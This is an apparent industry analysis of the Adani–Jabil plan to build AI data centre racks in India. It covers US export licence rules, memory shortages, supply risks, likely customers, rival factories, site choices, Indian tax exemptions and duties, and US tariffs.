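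"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H100 processor scores 15,832, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. NVIDIA gives two speeds for its Rubin processor, 35,000 and 50,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, which imply scores of 140,000 and 200,000 and a limit of between 60 and 86 processors. A single Vera Rubin rack has 72 processors, which would exceed the limit at the higher speed but not at the lower one. The limit covers all the computing power that Chinese customers use at a site or across linked sites, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between several customers or buildings.

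The factory would not need this licence, because it would build and test racks without supplying computing power to anyone. But the rule also covers re-exports and transfers within a country, so it would apply if the venture sold a rack to an Indian data centre knowing that the operator would exceed the limit. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so the venture could not safely ignore warning signs about a customer. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters to check customers carefully, including for indirect Chinese ownership.

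Export rules could also affect maintenance after delivery. An operator that later began serving Chinese companies above the limit would need a licence for the change of use. If it went ahead without one, the venture might have to stop maintaining its racks, because American law generally forbids anyone to service equipment while knowing that its owner has broken the export rules. Adani's data centres would face the licence rule more directly than the factory, since they might rent space or computing power to such customers. BIS exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

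The provision that lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list of five may matter most to the factory. If the Secretary added India, a licence exception for manufacturing might still let the venture import processors. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that, as first written, the exception covered development, production and storage by private companies without Chinese parents, but not AI training. Testing racks should count as production, but delivering them to an Indian data centre would not, so delivery could need a licence unless the buyer was American.

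These rules are already in force, although BIS is accepting comments on the November changes until 19 January 2027 and could revise them. Two separate proposals in Congress do not currently affect what the venture may do. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, as Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reported, but it has not become law. The November rule already does much of what the bill was meant to achieve. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

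### The memory shortage

AI data centres have made memory scarce for other buyers. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and committed AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14% that year and again in 2027. The shortage could therefore last until close to September 2027, when Jabil's fiscal 2028 begins.

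AI racks are linked to phones partly because both use low-power memory. Besides 20.7 terabytes of HBM, a Vera Rubin rack can hold 54 terabytes of this memory, or 1.5 terabytes for each of its 36 general-purpose processors. The 54 terabytes would be enough for 4,500 phones with 12 gigabytes each. A gigawatt of racks would need as much of this memory as 22.5 million such phones.

Buyers with long-term contracts, chiefly hyperscalers and NVIDIA, are the best protected. If the venture received finished trays, NVIDIA or the customer would already have obtained the memory inside them. The venture would be more exposed when making ordinary servers, storage systems and network equipment, because it might have to buy the memory itself. An Indian company ordering a few hundred servers would have little leverage with a memory maker and could face higher prices or long waits.

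The shortage also varies by type of memory. In June, Dastoor said supplies of DDR5, the current standard for servers, were decent, but he expected shortages of DDR4 and older types. Network and industrial equipment often uses older memory because its designs stay in production for years. These products can be hard to build because manufacturers have little interest in making the older memory, and switching to a newer type means redesigning and retesting the board.

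### How supply could fail

The most serious risk is probably that the venture fails to get an allocation of chips, which would leave the factory with only power and cooling equipment to make. Outsiders would find such a failure hard to detect, because the partners could finish a building, hire staff and announce gigawatts of capacity before anyone had committed to supplying processors. No published evidence shows that chipmakers have refused to supply the venture, but no company has said it will. A named customer with its own chips would be much better evidence of supply than a general partnership with NVIDIA or another chip designer.

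Licensing problems are less likely while India remains exempt. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission had arranged access to more than 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, so American rules were not preventing large purchases. In a February 2026 trade statement, India and the United States also promised to increase trade in GPUs and other data centre equipment. Exports to countries that need licences could be slower. The United States and the Emirates announced a large AI partnership in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not approve a major shipment to the Emirati company G42 until November. If the venture had to wait six months for a licence to export 100 turnkey racks, it would have $300 million tied up in them.

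Diversion, or secretly sending chips to a forbidden buyer, could make that a wider problem. In a suspected Indian case, Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia that year. *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cited an expert who said that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia faced the new curbs because they had acted as transshipment networks. BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face new licence requirements, so diversion by one Indian trader could affect a factory that had no part in it.

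A complete rack is hard to smuggle because it is heavy and needs liquid cooling. Individual trays are easier to move, and a factory constantly handles spare, faulty and returned ones. The venture would need to record every serial number and destroy scrapped processors under supervision. Chipmakers and American customers would probably insist on these controls before sending valuable parts to a new site.

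A shortage of cheap parts can also stop production. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, and Reuters reported that the Indian carmaker Maruti Suzuki had cut its near-term production plan for its first electric car by about two-thirds. Pumps and fans often contain similar magnets. Later that year, Honda had to halt or reduce production at several North American plants because it lacked basic chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company that does much of its packaging in China.

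A rack has so many parts that one will often be missing even when the supply chain is reliable. If a rack needs 500 different purchased items, and each is independently in stock 99.9% of the time, all of them will be available only about 61% of the time. Millions of dollars of processors could then sit idle because a coupling or cable is missing. Keeping several months' supply of the cheap parts would be sensible, since they make up a small share of the rack's cost.

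## Finding buyers in India and abroad

Adani and Jabil have not named a customer, and without one the venture would probably have no processors to put in its racks. It could sell to Adani's own data centres, to other operators in India, or to customers abroad. India is unlikely to need several gigawatts of new AI racks a year before 2030, so a factory on the scale the companies describe would have to export much of its output.

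### Who chooses the racks

The owner of a data centre often doesn't own the computers in it. AdaniConneX, which Adani Enterprises half owns, is mainly a landlord. It supplies the building, electricity and cooling under a long lease, and the tenant brings the servers and replaces them every few years. A hyperscaler's engineers also specify the racks and choose the factories that build them. Adani could offer lower rent to tenants who bought from the venture, but a hyperscaler is unlikely to let a landlord choose hardware that costs several times as much as the building.

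The landlord has more say over the equipment outside the racks. It normally buys the transformers, switchgear and main cooling plant, though large tenants may require it to use suppliers they have approved. Either side may buy the coolant distribution units. Adani's data centres could therefore give the venture steady orders for power and cooling equipment even if every tenant bought its racks elsewhere.

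Other Indian operators, including NTT, STT GDC, CtrlS and Airtel's subsidiary Nxtra, also lease space to tenants with their own computers. But companies that rent out processors by the hour have to buy the racks themselves. One of them, Yotta, said in February 2026 that it would spend more than $2 billion on a cluster of 20,736 NVIDIA processors, which would fill 288 racks of 72 processors each. A factory making 5,000 racks (one gigawatt) a year would produce that many in about three weeks, so the venture would need many such customers to stay busy.

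Banks, government departments and other businesses mostly buy ordinary servers from brands such as Dell, HPE and Lenovo. These companies choose the manufacturer, so the venture would have to sell to them rather than to their customers. Abroad, the most likely buyers are hyperscalers, which choose their own racks, and AI cloud companies similar to Yotta.

### Adani's own data centres

In February 2026 the Adani Group announced that it would invest $100 billion in AI data centres by 2035, with a target of 5 gigawatts. It expected this to prompt a further $150 billion of spending in areas such as server manufacturing, electrical equipment and cloud services. In the release, Adani Enterprises' *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), the group also promised to co-invest in Indian factories for transformers, power electronics and cooling equipment. It was therefore looking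 for manufacturing partners four months before it announced the alliance with Jabil.

The same release refers to AdaniConneX's "existing 2 GW national data centre", a figure that presumably includes sites under construction, signed leases and plans. That much capacity can't already be in use, because all of India's data centres together had about 1.7 gigawatts in 2025. In its investor updates that year, Adani Enterprises listed first phases of 17 megawatts in Chennai and about 10 each in Hyderabad and Noida, or under 40 in total. AdaniConneX has probably opened more since, but it would have had to grow more than fiftyfold to reach 2 gigawatts.

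| Project | Status | Who would choose the racks |
|---|---|---|
| First phases in Chennai, Hyderabad and Noida | Operating, fewer than 40 MW in 2025 | Tenants |
| Later phases in Hyderabad and Noida, and sites in Pune | Under construction in 2025, with some phases possibly open since | Tenants, including Microsoft in Hyderabad and Pune |
| Google campus in Visakhapatnam, gigawatt scale | Announced October 2025, with spending planned for 2026 to 2030 | Google |
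| Second Flipkart data centre | Announced February 2026, without a site, size or date | Probably Flipkart |
| The rest of the 5 GW | Target for 2035 | Unknown |

The Google campus is by far the largest named project. Google said it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh, with AdaniConneX and Airtel as partners. But Google already has manufacturers for the chips and servers it designs. The venture would need Google's approval to supply racks, like any other factory, and Adani's part in the project would mainly help with introductions. Flipkart, the Indian online retailer controlled by Walmart, is a smaller potential customer but perhaps an easier one to win. It runs much of its own computing, doesn't design chips and might value a nearby supplier.

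Adani's budget suggests that it may also buy computers itself. The investment bank Jefferies estimated in 2025 that India would need about $30 billion to add a little over 6 gigawatts of data centres, or about $5 billion per gigawatt. Adani plans to spend $20 billion per gigawatt, and the release lists $55 billion for renewable energy separately. The parts for a gigawatt of AI racks would cost about $15 billion, so a building and its racks would cost roughly the $20 billion Adani plans to spend. Adani Enterprises also said it would reserve "a significant portion of GPU capacity" for Indian start-ups and researchers, which it could promise more easily if it owned the processors.

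This is suggestive at best, because the group has published no breakdown and may expect higher building costs. But it matters a great deal to the venture. If Adani bought computers for one of the five gigawatts, it could order about 5,000 racks from its own factory without persuading any tenant. That would average around 560 racks a year from 2027 to 2035, a respectable start for a new plant but far from multi-gigawatt output. Even supplying all 5 gigawatts would average only 0.55 gigawatts a year.

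### How much India could absorb

The June release, as India Gazette reproduced it, attributes the figure of 5 to 8 gigawatts by 2030 only to "industry forecasts". The upper end matches the Jefferies estimate that India would grow from 1.7 gigawatts to 8. The lower end is close to a 2025 forecast by the property consultancy Colliers of more than 4.5 gigawatts by 2030. The companies may have used other reports, but the similarity of these two forecasts to the release's figures shows that such numbers come from firms that advise investors in data centres. The estimates measure the capacity of buildings, not orders for computers.

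India will probably have about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2026, allowing for a year of building since the Jefferies estimate. It would then have to add 0.75 gigawatts a year to reach 5 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or 1.5 a year to reach 8. The table shows how much a factory would have to export at each rate. The last column assumes that the forecast of 8 gigawatts comes true, that half the new capacity holds AI racks, and that the venture wins half of those orders, which would be a remarkable success for a newcomer.

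| Yearly factory output | Exports if it supplied all new capacity, 5 GW forecast | Exports if it supplied all new capacity, 8 GW forecast | Exports if it supplied a quarter, 8 GW forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 0.25 GW (25%) | None | 0.63 GW (63%) |
| 2 GW | 1.25 GW (63%) | 0.5 GW (25%) | 1.63 GW (81%) |
| 3 GW | 2.25 GW (75%) | 1.5 GW (50%) | 2.63 GW (88%) |

If operators replaced the computers in India's existing 2 gigawatts of data centres every five or six years, they would add orders for 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts a year. But many older halls lack the power and pipework for liquid-cooled racks, so much of these orders would be for ordinary servers.

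The forecasts could also prove too low. Both came out before Google announced its Visakhapatnam campus, and Reliance, Tata Consultancy Services and others have since announced very large sites. Property consultancies also tend to count space for rent and leave out buildings that cloud companies own. If India reached 12 gigawatts by 2030, it would add 2.5 gigawatts a year, and a factory making equipment for two gigawatts a year could in principle sell all of it in India. But problems with power connections, land and chip supply usually delay large campuses, and some of the announced ones will overlap or never open.

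The release also mentions more than $50 billion of planned spending by hyperscalers in India, again without a source. The figure may well come from pledges that Microsoft and Amazon made within a day of each other in December 2025, of $17.5 billion and $35 billion, which total $52.5 billion. Amazon's pledge covers all its Indian businesses up to 2030, including its online shop and deliveries. Only part of the total will be spent on racks, and much of that part will pay for processors.

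A tax holiday in India's 2026 national budget should increase demand. Until 2047, it exempts foreign cloud companies from tax on services they sell to the rest of the world from Indian data centres. This could help the venture by bringing more computing to India, where the racks would count as domestic sales. ANI's *Adani-Jabil AI Data Centre Manufacturing Alliance* (2026) lists the tax holiday among the alliance's main attractions because it "boosts export competitiveness", but the exemption applies to cloud companies and does not directly reduce the cost of an exported rack.

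### The $3 trillion market

Adani and Jabil put the worldwide opportunity at more than $3 trillion over seven years, "driven by structural investments in AI compute". They gave no source for the figure and did not define what it includes. Several well-known estimates are close to it, though none covers seven years. Morgan Stanley expected about $2.9 trillion of data centre spending from 2025 to 2028, including buildings. McKinsey expected $5.2 trillion of spending on AI data centres by 2030, of which $3.1 trillion would go on chips and computing hardware.

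The figure of $3 trillion is not an inflated estimate of total spending and may be too low. It comes to about $430 billion a year. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and their equipment. At that pace, the four companies alone would pass $3 trillion in less than five years.

The $3 trillion figure is a poor measure of what the venture could sell, because most of the money goes to companies that design and make chips. McKinsey divided AI data centre spending into about 60% for computing hardware, 25% for power and cooling, and 15% for land and buildings. On that split, hardware would account for $1.8 trillion. If a manufacturer that receives finished trays adds about a tenth of the value, as Tom's Hardware's estimate implies, its integration work would be worth $180 billion. Power and cooling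 would account for $750 billion, but McKinsey includes power stations and transmission lines in that category. If half of it buys the kind of equipment the venture plans to make, the venture's potential market is about $555 billion, or $79 billion a year.

So contract manufacturers and equipment makers could compete for a little under a fifth of the headline figure. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Schneider Electric, Eaton and Vertiv already hold much of that business. A 2% share would bring the venture about $1.6 billion a year. Its reported revenue could be much higher under turnkey contracts, but most of that would go to the chipmakers.

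### Jabil's AI customers

Jabil is the partner with customers who already buy AI hardware. It expected $13.6 billion of AI-related revenue in fiscal 2026, which is 38% of the $36.0 billion total given in Baystreet.ca's *Jabil Capsizes on Q4 Figures*. On the June call, Dastoor expected AI revenue to grow about as fast in fiscal 2027 as in fiscal 2026, which would take it to roughly $20.5 billion. AI revenue also includes network equipment, optical parts and machines for testing chips, so racks and servers account for only part of these figures.

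Jabil has three hyperscaler customers, which it has not named in its results. Amazon is probably one. Around the end of 2024, Jabil gave Amazon a warrant, which is a right to buy Jabil shares at a fixed price. The right takes effect in stages as Amazon pays Jabil for goods and services. Those payments could be for warehouse automation equipment, which Jabil also makes, so the warrant alone doesn't prove that Amazon buys servers from it.

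Jabil started with one type of product for its second hyperscaler customer, apparently storage, and then added others, according to LSEG's transcript. Dastoor said that a couple of years earlier nobody at the company had imagined the account would become so large. Jabil does this customer's work in Mexico. It hopes to expand its business with the third hyperscaler, won in 2026, in the same way. It expects revenue from that customer to be a couple of hundred million dollars in fiscal 2027 and $1 billion or more in fiscal 2028.

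StockStory reported that by September four customers were each bringing Jabil more than $1 billion a year in AI revenue. Jabil's third hyperscaler customer was still far below that level, so the four can't all be hyperscalers unless Jabil has won another since June. At least two are probably makers of chips, chip-testing machines or network equipment, who would have little use for a rack factory in India.

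Revenue also doesn't reliably indicate the number of racks. At $3 million each, $1 billion would buy about 330 turnkey racks, which draw less than 70 megawatts. Under consignment, at a fee of $100,000 a rack, $1 billion would represent 10,000 racks, or 2 gigawatts. When Jabil or the venture announces a large contract, readers will need to know which type it is to estimate the number of racks from its value.

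The best first customer for the Indian factory would be a hyperscaler that already works with Jabil, designs its own chips and is expanding in India. It would bring its own supply of processors, and Jabil would already know its designs. Amazon fits if it does buy servers from Jabil. However, the Indian factory would have to compete for orders with Jabil's factories elsewhere. When an analyst asked where Jabil would make products for the third hyperscaler, Dastoor said it might be North Carolina or somewhere else, and that having several sites to choose from was "a good problem to have".

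### How a hyperscaler approves a factory

Hyperscalers approve both the supplier and the site. Three have already approved Jabil as a supplier, but the venture would be a new company half-owned by Adani. Customers would check the venture's finances, ownership and exposure to sanctions, and ask who could see their designs. Some might prefer to sign with Jabil and let it subcontract the work to India, which would keep Jabil responsible for quality.

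Inspectors then audit the site. They look at fire protection, working conditions, electrical safety and how the factory tracks each part. They also examine security, because someone who tampered with a server's firmware could access the data of thousands of companies. A hyperscaler normally requires a separate, locked production area, cameras, and records of everyone who handled each machine.

The factory then builds a few racks while the customer's engineers watch, and compares the test results with those from a site the customer already uses. If the results match, it makes a larger pilot batch with its normal workers at normal speed. The customer puts these racks in a data centre and runs real or simulated work on them for some weeks. The customer releases volume orders only after this trial, usually in steps.

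A handful of good racks is not enough to show that a factory is reliable. Suppose the customer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of trays are faulty. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no fault in *n* trays would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 299. With 27 trays in a rack, the factory would have to build about a dozen racks without a single faulty tray, and one fault would mean a longer trial. Those racks would contain some $36 million of parts, including scarce processors that the customer would have to risk on an untested factory.

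Hyperscalers don't publish how long it takes to get from the first audit to volume orders, but six months to a year is a reasonable guess for a new building, and less for a plant where Jabil already makes similar products. To ship in quantity during Jabil's fiscal 2028, the venture would therefore need a committed customer before the building was finished, so that audits and training could take place during construction.

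Approval also slows later changes. Once a customer has approved a product, the factory usually can't replace a cable, a coolant hose or a soldering process without the customer's consent, and a replacement may have to repeat much of the testing. This conflicts with Gautam Adani's aim of making more of each system in India. Including Indian parts in the first approved design would be easier than adding them later, but it would make the first approval harder.

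### Rival factories in India

Several companies already make servers in India, and the venture would compete with them for orders, engineers and the attention of chip suppliers. Their published capacity figures are incomplete and use different units.

| Owner | Place | Products | Published capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and Sanmina | Chennai | Network, communications and data centre hardware | None | Operating |
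| Lenovo | Puducherry | Servers, including AI servers | 50,000 AI servers and 2,400 GPU servers a year | Announced September 2024, with production due from 2025 |
| HPE, with the Indian manufacturer VVDN | Manesar, near Delhi | Servers | $1 billion of servers over five years | Announced July 2023, now operating |
| Netweb | Faridabad, near Delhi | AI servers and computing clusters, some to NVIDIA designs | None in racks or gigawatts | Operating |
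| Jabil alone | Maharashtra, with a plant planned in Gujarat | Network equipment and other electronics | None | Maharashtra operating, Gujarat not yet producing |

These plants are small compared with the venture's plans. If each of Lenovo's 2,400 GPU servers held eight processors, a common design, a year's output would contain 19,200 processors. That would fill about 267 racks of 72, or about 5% of a gigawatt of capacity. Lenovo's 50,000 other AI servers are probably much less powerful machines for businesses.

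Reliance and Sanmina look like the most serious competitors. Sanmina bought the manufacturing business of ZT Systems, an American specialist in AI racks, from AMD in October 2025, so it has the experience that an Indian plant would need. Reliance is building large data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat and has a strong incentive to order from its own factory, as Adani would from the venture with Jabil. Each group may therefore shut the other out of much of the Indian market.

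In 2025 Netweb won an order worth about 17 billion rupees (some $180 million) for servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, linked to the government's IndiaAI programme. As an Indian-owned supplier with its own designs, Netweb has an advantage in public tenders. The half-American Adani–Jabil venture could still make boards or racks for such companies, which might be easier than bidding against them.

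Foxconn is the largest maker of AI servers in the world and already has big iPhone factories in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, with managers who know how to hire and train thousands of workers there. If a hyperscaler wanted racks made in India, Foxconn could probably start sooner than the Adani–Jabil venture, which has no site. But hyperscalers dislike depending on one manufacturer, which is a good reason for them to give Jabil some of the work.

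### Exporting from India

The iPhone is the best evidence that India can export complicated electronics for a demanding American customer. Apple's suppliers made very few iPhones in India before 2020, but in the year to March 2025 they exported about 1.5 trillion rupees' worth (roughly $17 billion at the time). An Indian rack factory would give hyperscalers an alternative to plants in China and Taiwan. It would be closer than Mexico to data centres in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, though American licence rules complicate sales to several of those countries.

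One gigawatt of turnkey racks would be worth at least $15 billion, equal to nearly 40% of all the electronics India exported in the year to March 2025. Apple committed itself to India and brought several suppliers with it, but no hyperscaler has yet said it will do the same for racks.

Transport would add little to the cost of a turnkey rack, and air is cheaper than sea once interest is included. Flying a crated 2-tonne rack worth $3 million would cost about $12,000 at $6 a kilogram, or 0.4% of its value. Sea freight would cost less, but it would tie up the $3 million for a month or more, adding about $20,000 in interest at 8%.

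Cheap labour is a weak argument too, at least for racks. If assembling and testing a rack took 300 hours, and labour cost $35 an hour less in India than in the United States, the saving would be $10,500, which the air freight would use up. The actual hours vary by product, but they would have to be several times higher to make much difference to the price of a $3 million rack. Wages matter more for switchgear and power distribution units, which need a lot of cutting, bolting and wiring and contain no costly processors. But they are heavy for their price, so they would have to go by sea.

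Speed is the main reason to build near the customer. Most large AI data centres are in the United States, and rack designs often change during production. When engineers in Texas find a faulty coupling, they can fly to a factory in Mexico the same day and have corrected racks on a lorry within the week. NVIDIA's partners are building near customers for this reason, with Foxconn making AI systems in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth. Jabil has done the same in Mexico, Memphis and North Carolina.

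These American and Mexican plants weaken the case for exports from the venture in particular. Jabil would have to share the profit on any rack made with Adani, so it would probably send American orders to India only if its own sites were full or the customer asked. Those sites could well fill up, since AI revenue is growing by about half each year, but Jabil was also adding 10% to its worldwide floor space, according to LSEG's transcript of the June call.

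The more promising export markets are places where neither partner has a plant nearby, such as the Gulf, Southeast Asia and perhaps Australia. A hyperscaler that had approved the factory for its Indian data centres could extend the approval to its other sites in the region with little extra work. Domestic orders would therefore have to come first, and exports might follow a year or two later.

A hyperscaler is unlikely to announce which factory it has chosen, so the evidence may be indirect. Jabil could say that it had placed the third hyperscaler's work in India, or the venture could advertise for staff with experience of a particular customer's audits. Customs data would eventually show large exports of complete servers. A memorandum with an Adani data centre would be much weaker evidence than any of these, unless it specified who was buying the computers.

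## Choosing a site and making the venture pay

Adani and Jabil have not announced a site, so the comparison of states below is this report's own analysis. The choice will probably affect the factory's start date more than its earnings, because most of a rack's cost is imported parts, which cost about the same in every state. Earnings depend far more on who pays for those parts.

### What the site needs

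The test hall would need about 10 megawatts of electricity for each gigawatt of racks the factory makes in a year. The price of that power hardly matters. A two-day test of a 200-kilowatt rack uses 9,600 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $800 at 8 rupees per kilowatt-hour. A state that charged 2 rupees less would save the venture $200 on a $3 million product. A second grid connection or a large battery would be worth more than a lower power price, since a power cut can waste a whole test.

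Racks exported by air need an airport served by large cargo planes. A rack stands more than two metres tall and normally travels upright, but the hold of a passenger jet only fits cargo up to about 1.6 metres high. A Boeing 777 freighter can lift about 100 tonnes, or 50 crated racks of two tonnes each. A factory that made a gigawatt of racks a year and exported them all would fill one of these freighters roughly every three working days. Transformers and switchgear are heavy and less urgent, so they need a port.

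At 300 hours of assembly and testing per rack, building a gigawatt of racks a year would take 1.5 million hours of work, or about 750 full-time technicians. Even with engineers, buyers and warehouse staff added, that would fall short of the "thousands of highly skilled engineering jobs" that Adani Group and Jabil promised in June. To create that many, the venture would also have to make circuit boards or power equipment, or build several gigawatts of racks a year. It would have the most trouble hiring people who can trace a fault across power, coolant, firmware and high-speed links, and most of them already work for other electronics manufacturers.

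### Four plausible states

| State | What Adani has there | What Jabil has there | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Headquarters, Mundra port and industrial zone, Ahmedabad airport | A planned factory | Adani could supply land and power quickly | Fewer experienced electronics workers, very hot summers |
| Tamil Nadu | Kattupalli port, a data centre in Chennai | A 2024 memorandum with the state | India's largest electronics exporter | Rivals compete for the same staff |
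| Maharashtra | Mumbai and Navi Mumbai airports, data centre sites in Pune | A working factory near Pune | Existing staff, good air freight, switchgear suppliers | Expensive land, and less for Adani to contribute |
| Andhra Pradesh | Two ports, a share in the Google campus | No announced factory | Close to a possible large customer | Smaller electronics workforce, fewer cargo flights |

Gujarat looks like the most likely site. Adani already makes solar panels at Mundra, so it has experience building and staffing factories there, and Jabil has its own plans in the state. But Mundra is more than 300 kilometres from Ahmedabad, and experienced server engineers might not want to move there. A site near Ahmedabad would make hiring and air freight easier, though it would make less use of Adani's port at Mundra.

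Tamil Nadu would be the better choice if the partners cared most about recruitment. It accounted for about 40% of India's electronics exports in the year to March 2025, and its suppliers already work to the standards of demanding foreign customers. Maharashtra may offer the fastest start, because Jabil could train people at its existing plant there and perhaps lend the venture some space. The partners could also split the work, making racks near an airport and heavy power equipment near a port, but two sites would need two sets of managers and inspections.

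A state government will probably reveal the location before the companies do. Indian states like to publicise large investments, and an official approval of land and incentives normally includes figures for spending and jobs. An application for a grid connection of 10 megawatts or more would be better evidence, because power companies usually require a deposit.

### The tax holiday does not cover the factory

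In their June release, Adani Group and Jabil wrote that the tax holiday to 2047 "significantly enhances the global export competitiveness of India-based manufacturing". The official texts don't directly support this. The holiday is for foreign cloud companies. Indian companies that run the data centres still pay tax on their profits, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026). The venture would sell equipment, so it would get no exemption, and neither would AdaniConneX.

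India's president approved looser conditions for the tax holiday on 17 August, according to Rao (2026) in *India's Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026*. A foreign cloud company no longer needs the government to approve it by name, and the Indian operator may lease the data centre instead of owning it. Sales to users in India still have to go through an Indian reseller.

One surviving condition of the tax exemption could affect who buys the racks. The tax department's questions and answers, reproduced in TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026), specify that the foreign company may "not own or operate any of the physical infrastructure" or other resources of the data centre. If that includes servers, as it appears to, a foreign cloud company that wanted the exemption would need an Indian company to own or lease them. It could use its own Indian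 subsidiary or ask an operator such as AdaniConneX to buy the servers. The cloud company would still choose the design and probably the manufacturer, but Adani would have a reason to take part in the purchase.

### Two exemptions for electronics manufacturing

The August law also contains two less publicised exemptions that are more relevant to the venture. Both apply to foreign companies that work with an Indian contract manufacturer in a customs-bonded area, where goods are free of import duty until they leave.

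The first exempts a foreign company's income from supplying machinery or tooling that it continues to own. A hyperscaler could place its own test equipment in the Indian factory without paying Indian tax on the income from lending it. This exemption now lasts until the 2040–41 tax year, ten years longer than the version in the February budget. The second exempts a foreign company's income from selling components that it stores in a bonded warehouse for the manufacturer. A chip or memory supplier could keep stock beside the factory, and the venture could buy each part just before using it. This exemption took effect on 1 October 2026 and lasts until March 2041.

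The exemptions apply only to "specified electronic goods". Lok Sabha's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026), as introduced in India's lower house of parliament, lists servers and their sub-assemblies as well as phones, laptops and tablets, so compute trays should qualify. A complete AI rack is less certain to qualify, because the list does not name racks and a rack also contains network switches, power shelves and pipes. Transformers, switchgear and coolant distribution units for the building almost certainly do not qualify.

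The factory must also make the goods on behalf of a foreign company. Racks for Google or Amazon could meet that test, but racks that an Adani data centre ordered for itself probably would not. If a hyperscaler signed its contract with Jabil in the United States, and Jabil subcontracted the work to the venture, Jabil might count as the foreign company. The partners would then have a tax reason to choose this arrangement, which some customers may prefer anyway.

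The venture itself would pay the normal company tax. India's standard concessional rate is 22%. A 10% surcharge on the tax and a 4% levy on the total raise this to about 25.2%. A 15% rate was available only to new manufacturers that started production by March 2024.

### Subsidies for servers and components

India's main subsidy for computer makers is the production-linked incentive for IT hardware, which the government approved in 2023 with a budget of 170 billion rupees. It pays manufacturers, including server makers, a percentage of their additional sales. But applications closed in August 2023, so the venture could not join unless the government opened another round or replaced the scheme.

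The Press Information Bureau reports that the 2026 budget raised the Electronics Components Manufacturing Scheme's allocation from about 220 billion rupees to 400 billion (some $4.1 billion), after the scheme attracted 149 applications. The scheme supports parts such as circuit boards, not finished racks, so a factory that only assembled imported trays would get little from it. The first application round for most components closed in September 2025, before the venture became public, so the partners would need a later round.

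In 2025, Tamil Nadu and Gujarat both promised to broadly match the central government's grants for component makers. The extra money would matter most if the venture installed board lines, which are expensive and hard to keep busy at first. A subsidy could make those lines affordable before the venture had steady board orders, but it would also tempt the partners to build them too early.

India's public procurement rules also favour products with more local content. Suppliers generally need at least 50% for the strongest preference and 20% for a weaker one. If finished trays account for about 90% of a server's cost, a rack built around imported trays would miss both thresholds. The venture would have to make much more than the rack in India to gain an advantage in most government tenders.

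### Indian duties on imported parts

India charges no basic customs duty on processors, memory, bare circuit boards or most computer parts, because it joined an international agreement on information technology products in the 1990s. This keeps the factory's costs down. But India also charges no basic duty on finished servers, so the venture would normally have no tariff protection at home against racks imported from Mexico or Taiwan. India introduced an authorisation system for server imports in late 2023. Tightening it would help local factories but annoy the cloud companies that the tax holiday is meant to attract.

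By contrast, power and cooling equipment such as pumps, heat exchangers, breakers and transformers commonly carries a basic duty of about 7.5% to 10%, plus a surcharge of a tenth of that duty. This gives an Indian factory some protection when it sells finished units in India, though it pays similar duties on any foreign breakers and pumps inside them. Some network switches also carry duty, so it matters how customs classifies a complete rack. The partners could ask customs for an advance ruling on this, and KPMG (2026) notes that the budget proposed extending the validity of such rulings from three years to five.

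Importers also pay an 18% goods and services tax, but businesses can normally reclaim it or set it against the tax on their own sales, so it mainly affects cash flow. A factory that imported $8 billion of parts a year would owe about $120 million of this tax every month and would have to wait to recover it. Working in a bonded area would postpone the payment. The 2026 budget made such areas easier to use by letting companies move goods between bonded warehouses without an officer's prior permission, according to KPMG. It also created a class of approved manufacturers that may pay import duty monthly, instead of at each shipment, until March 2028. The venture may benefit little from this because it may not be importing much before then.

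A special economic zone, such as the one at Mundra, offers similar relief on exports, but sales from it to the rest of India count as imports. Kotak Neo's *Budget 2026–27* (2026) lists a one-time concession on those domestic sales, though a factory planned for 2028 should not depend on a temporary measure. A bonded factory outside a zone seems simpler if the first customers are likely to be Indian data centres.

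### American tariffs on equipment made in India

American tariffs have changed too often for the venture to plan around a single rate. In February 2026 the United States agreed to reduce its general tariff on Indian goods to 18%. Later that month the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law used to impose such tariffs did not authorise them. The president then imposed a temporary worldwide tariff under another law, which limited it to 150 days unless Congress extended it. That period ended in July, so any general tariff on Indian goods in December 2026 depends on an extension or on newer measures. Exporters have to check the tariff on each product.

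Servers have usually been exempt from America's general tariffs, and the venture's sales there depend on that continuing. A 10% tariff on a $3 million rack would be $300,000, three times the $100,000 that a manufacturer might earn for integrating it. Even a 1% tariff would cost more than the factory could save on labour. In January 2026 the United States also imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips and products containing them, but exempted those for American data centres. If it broadened that tariff and dropped the exemption, racks from India could quickly become uncompetitive.

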